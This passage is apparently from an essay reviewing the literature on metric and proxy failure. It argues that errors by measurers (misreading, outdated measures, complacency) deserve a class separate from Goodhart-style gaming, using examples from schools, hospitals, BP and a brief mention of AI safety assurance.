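Manheim, who helped to write the narrower classification, takes a wider view in *Building less-flawed metrics*. It describes four problems with metrics, and only perverse incentives depend on how the people being measured respond. Imperfect correlation, which the regressional type already covers, can mislead a measurer even if nobody's behaviour changes. Measurers also choose what is easy to measure or understand over what matters. "Fat intake", for example, is a simple nutrition figure, but it combines trans fats, which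 are harmful, with polyunsaturated fats, which seem to be beneficial. The goal may also be incoherent. If members of a committee want different things from a school, they may settle on a measure that serves none of their purposes. Smith's list omits this problem, though it is plainly a measurer's failure.

Manheim also describes measurers putting existing measures to new uses. England introduced a phonics check for six-year-olds, which research had found useful for identifying children at risk of reading difficulties. According to Manheim, it quickly became a way to hold teachers and schools to account. A test can be good for the first purpose and poor for the second even if every teacher ignores the stakes. Manheim cites a case-mix problem in rankings of American states, where one state's schools can do worse than another's on average but better for every group of pupils.

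The framework gives less attention to what happens once a measure is in use. Manheim's process for designing metrics has six steps, and the first five cover understanding the system, settling the goals and choosing or planning the measures. The sixth is a single line advising designers to revisit their metrics routinely. Manheim also suggests setting review dates and watching the behaviour that a measure encourages, such as overzealous selling, which would show up in fewer repeat sales. This is good advice, but it mainly helps to catch misbehaviour by the people being measured. The process has no step for checking whether the people who read a figure understand it.

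Manheim suggests reducing the damage from a misreading by using metrics as feedback instead of tying rewards to them. A driver can rarely work out what is wrong with a car from a strange engine noise, but the noise is a very good reason to have someone look. Goddard and Smith made much the same point when they advised NHS managers to use an indicator as a "can-opener".

John and colleagues argue that proxy failure requires rewards or selection, as well as a system complex enough for agents to raise the proxy without serving the goal. But they also observe that random change alone should tend to separate the proxy from the goal, because a regulator chooses a proxy to suit a limited set of circumstances and the future can bring countless others. This drift can cause proxy failure without optimisation, though they mention it only as a step in arguing that optimisation makes the drift worse.

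They give several reasons why a proxy may stay in use after it has stopped being informative. A better proxy may cost too much, or nobody may be pressing the regulator to change it. A regulator who changes first may also suffer for it. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up. Princeton measured its students, but it also had to compete for applicants, so it went back to a measure it knew was flawed.

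John and colleagues argue that pressure on the regulator limits proxy failure. A company that rewards its sales staff for the wrong thing loses money and may go bankrupt, whereas a public body with a bad measure may continue for years. If they are right, measurers' failures should last longest where nobody judges the measurer. BP fits this view poorly, because it was a large company in a competitive market but relied on injury rates until the Texas City refinery exploded. Competition can correct a measure only when the measure's faults affect profits, and the danger of a rare explosion may not affect them for many years.

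John and colleagues use medicines as an example of upkeep. Over the twentieth century, drug companies found ways around regulations and governments responded with new ones, and medicines are now far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. They also repeat a warning from a book about Amazon that, without a regular, independent check on a metric, one should assume something will eventually make it drift. This applies whether the cause is physical, like silt, or deliberate, like drug companies getting around regulations.

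In another commentary on their paper, Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue that proxy failure contributes to poor measurement in psychology. For example, a researcher whose career depends on the number of papers they publish may prefer a quick questionnaire to one that would take a year to validate. The researcher is measuring the patients who fill it in while being measured by the university that counts the papers, so the bad questionnaire is both a measurer's failure and a response to being measured. Higgins and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how easily people can read a proxy and how closely it tracks the goal. A measurer who simplifies a figure to prevent misreading may therefore make it less accurate.

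Assurance, a category used in AI safety research, comes closer to describing the measurer's continuing work. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind divided the field's technical problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want, robustness means keeping it within safe limits when conditions change or somebody attacks it, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. A developer who stops examining a model because its safety scores look good has failed at assurance, even if the model did nothing to raise them.

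However, this division sorts areas of research and does not diagnose failures. If a developer treats a bias score as a measure of prejudice when it mostly reflects reasoning, the mistake could belong to specification or to assurance. Assurance tools also depend on people using them properly. A monitor, for example, does not help if the person who receives its fault report mistakes it for noise.

Mateusz's 2025 scheme would be a good starting point for a fuller classification because it has a category for beliefs that have gone out of date, but it would still need one for people who stop looking. The simplest arrangement is probably to keep the Goodhart types for failures caused by optimisation and add a separate class for errors in choosing, reading and maintaining a measure that would occur even if whatever is being measured did not react.

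### What a separate class would change

Suppose a health authority discovers that a hospital with excellent figures has been giving poor care. If it considered only the Goodhart types, it would ask how somebody had pushed the figures up. Including the measurer's failures would give it three more explanations to test: misinterpretation, ossification and complacency.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy | Who has to act |
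|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital gamed the measure | The gap between figures and care is wider where more depends on the figures | Audit the records or lower the stakes | The hospital and whoever sets the rewards |
| Officials misread the figures | Someone who reanalyses the same records reaches a different conclusion | Allow for chance and circumstances, and drop claims the measure cannot support | Whoever interprets and publishes the figures |
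| The measure went out of date | The gap opened when the work changed, even where nothing depended on the figures | Revise the measure and run both versions for a while | Whoever controls the definition |
| Officials stopped looking | Visits became rarer as the figures improved, and random visits find problems | Inspect some organisations with good figures | Whoever decides where inspectors go |

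The authority can estimate how much of the gap comes from gaming if some hospitals have little at stake. Suppose that hospitals with a bonus for short waits report that 90% of patients leave within four hours, but an independent check finds that 84% do. Similar hospitals without a bonus report 88%, and the check finds 83%. The bonus might then account for 1 of the 6 points, and the other 5 might come from a definition that leaves out some of the waiting. If so, an authority that punished the first group for all 6 points would be blaming it mostly for somebody else's mistake. The estimate depends on how well the two groups match, and hospitals without a bonus may still inflate their figures to protect their reputations.

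A remedy for one kind of failure can make another kind worse. An audit would confirm that the clinic had counted its missed appointments correctly, and officials might then become more confident in their mistaken view that it was badly run. Keeping a measure secret makes gaming harder, but it also prevents outsiders from pointing out that the measure is obsolete.

A separate class also has the drawback of giving those being measured a respectable excuse. A hospital that has falsified its records would rather discuss the faults of the measure. The authority should therefore ask for evidence of the kind in the table before it accepts that the fault was its own or concludes that the hospital cheated.

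Responsibility is the hardest part to change, because the authority usually decides what to investigate. It can audit a hospital, but the hospital cannot investigate why the authority cancelled its visits. If the authority investigates alone, it will probably find more gaming than error, because it examines the hospital more closely than itself. Somebody outside the authority therefore needs access to the hospital's records and to the authority's reasoning, including what officials concluded from each figure, when they last reviewed the measure and which visits they decided not to make. The authority will find it difficult to learn from these decisions if it keeps no record of them.
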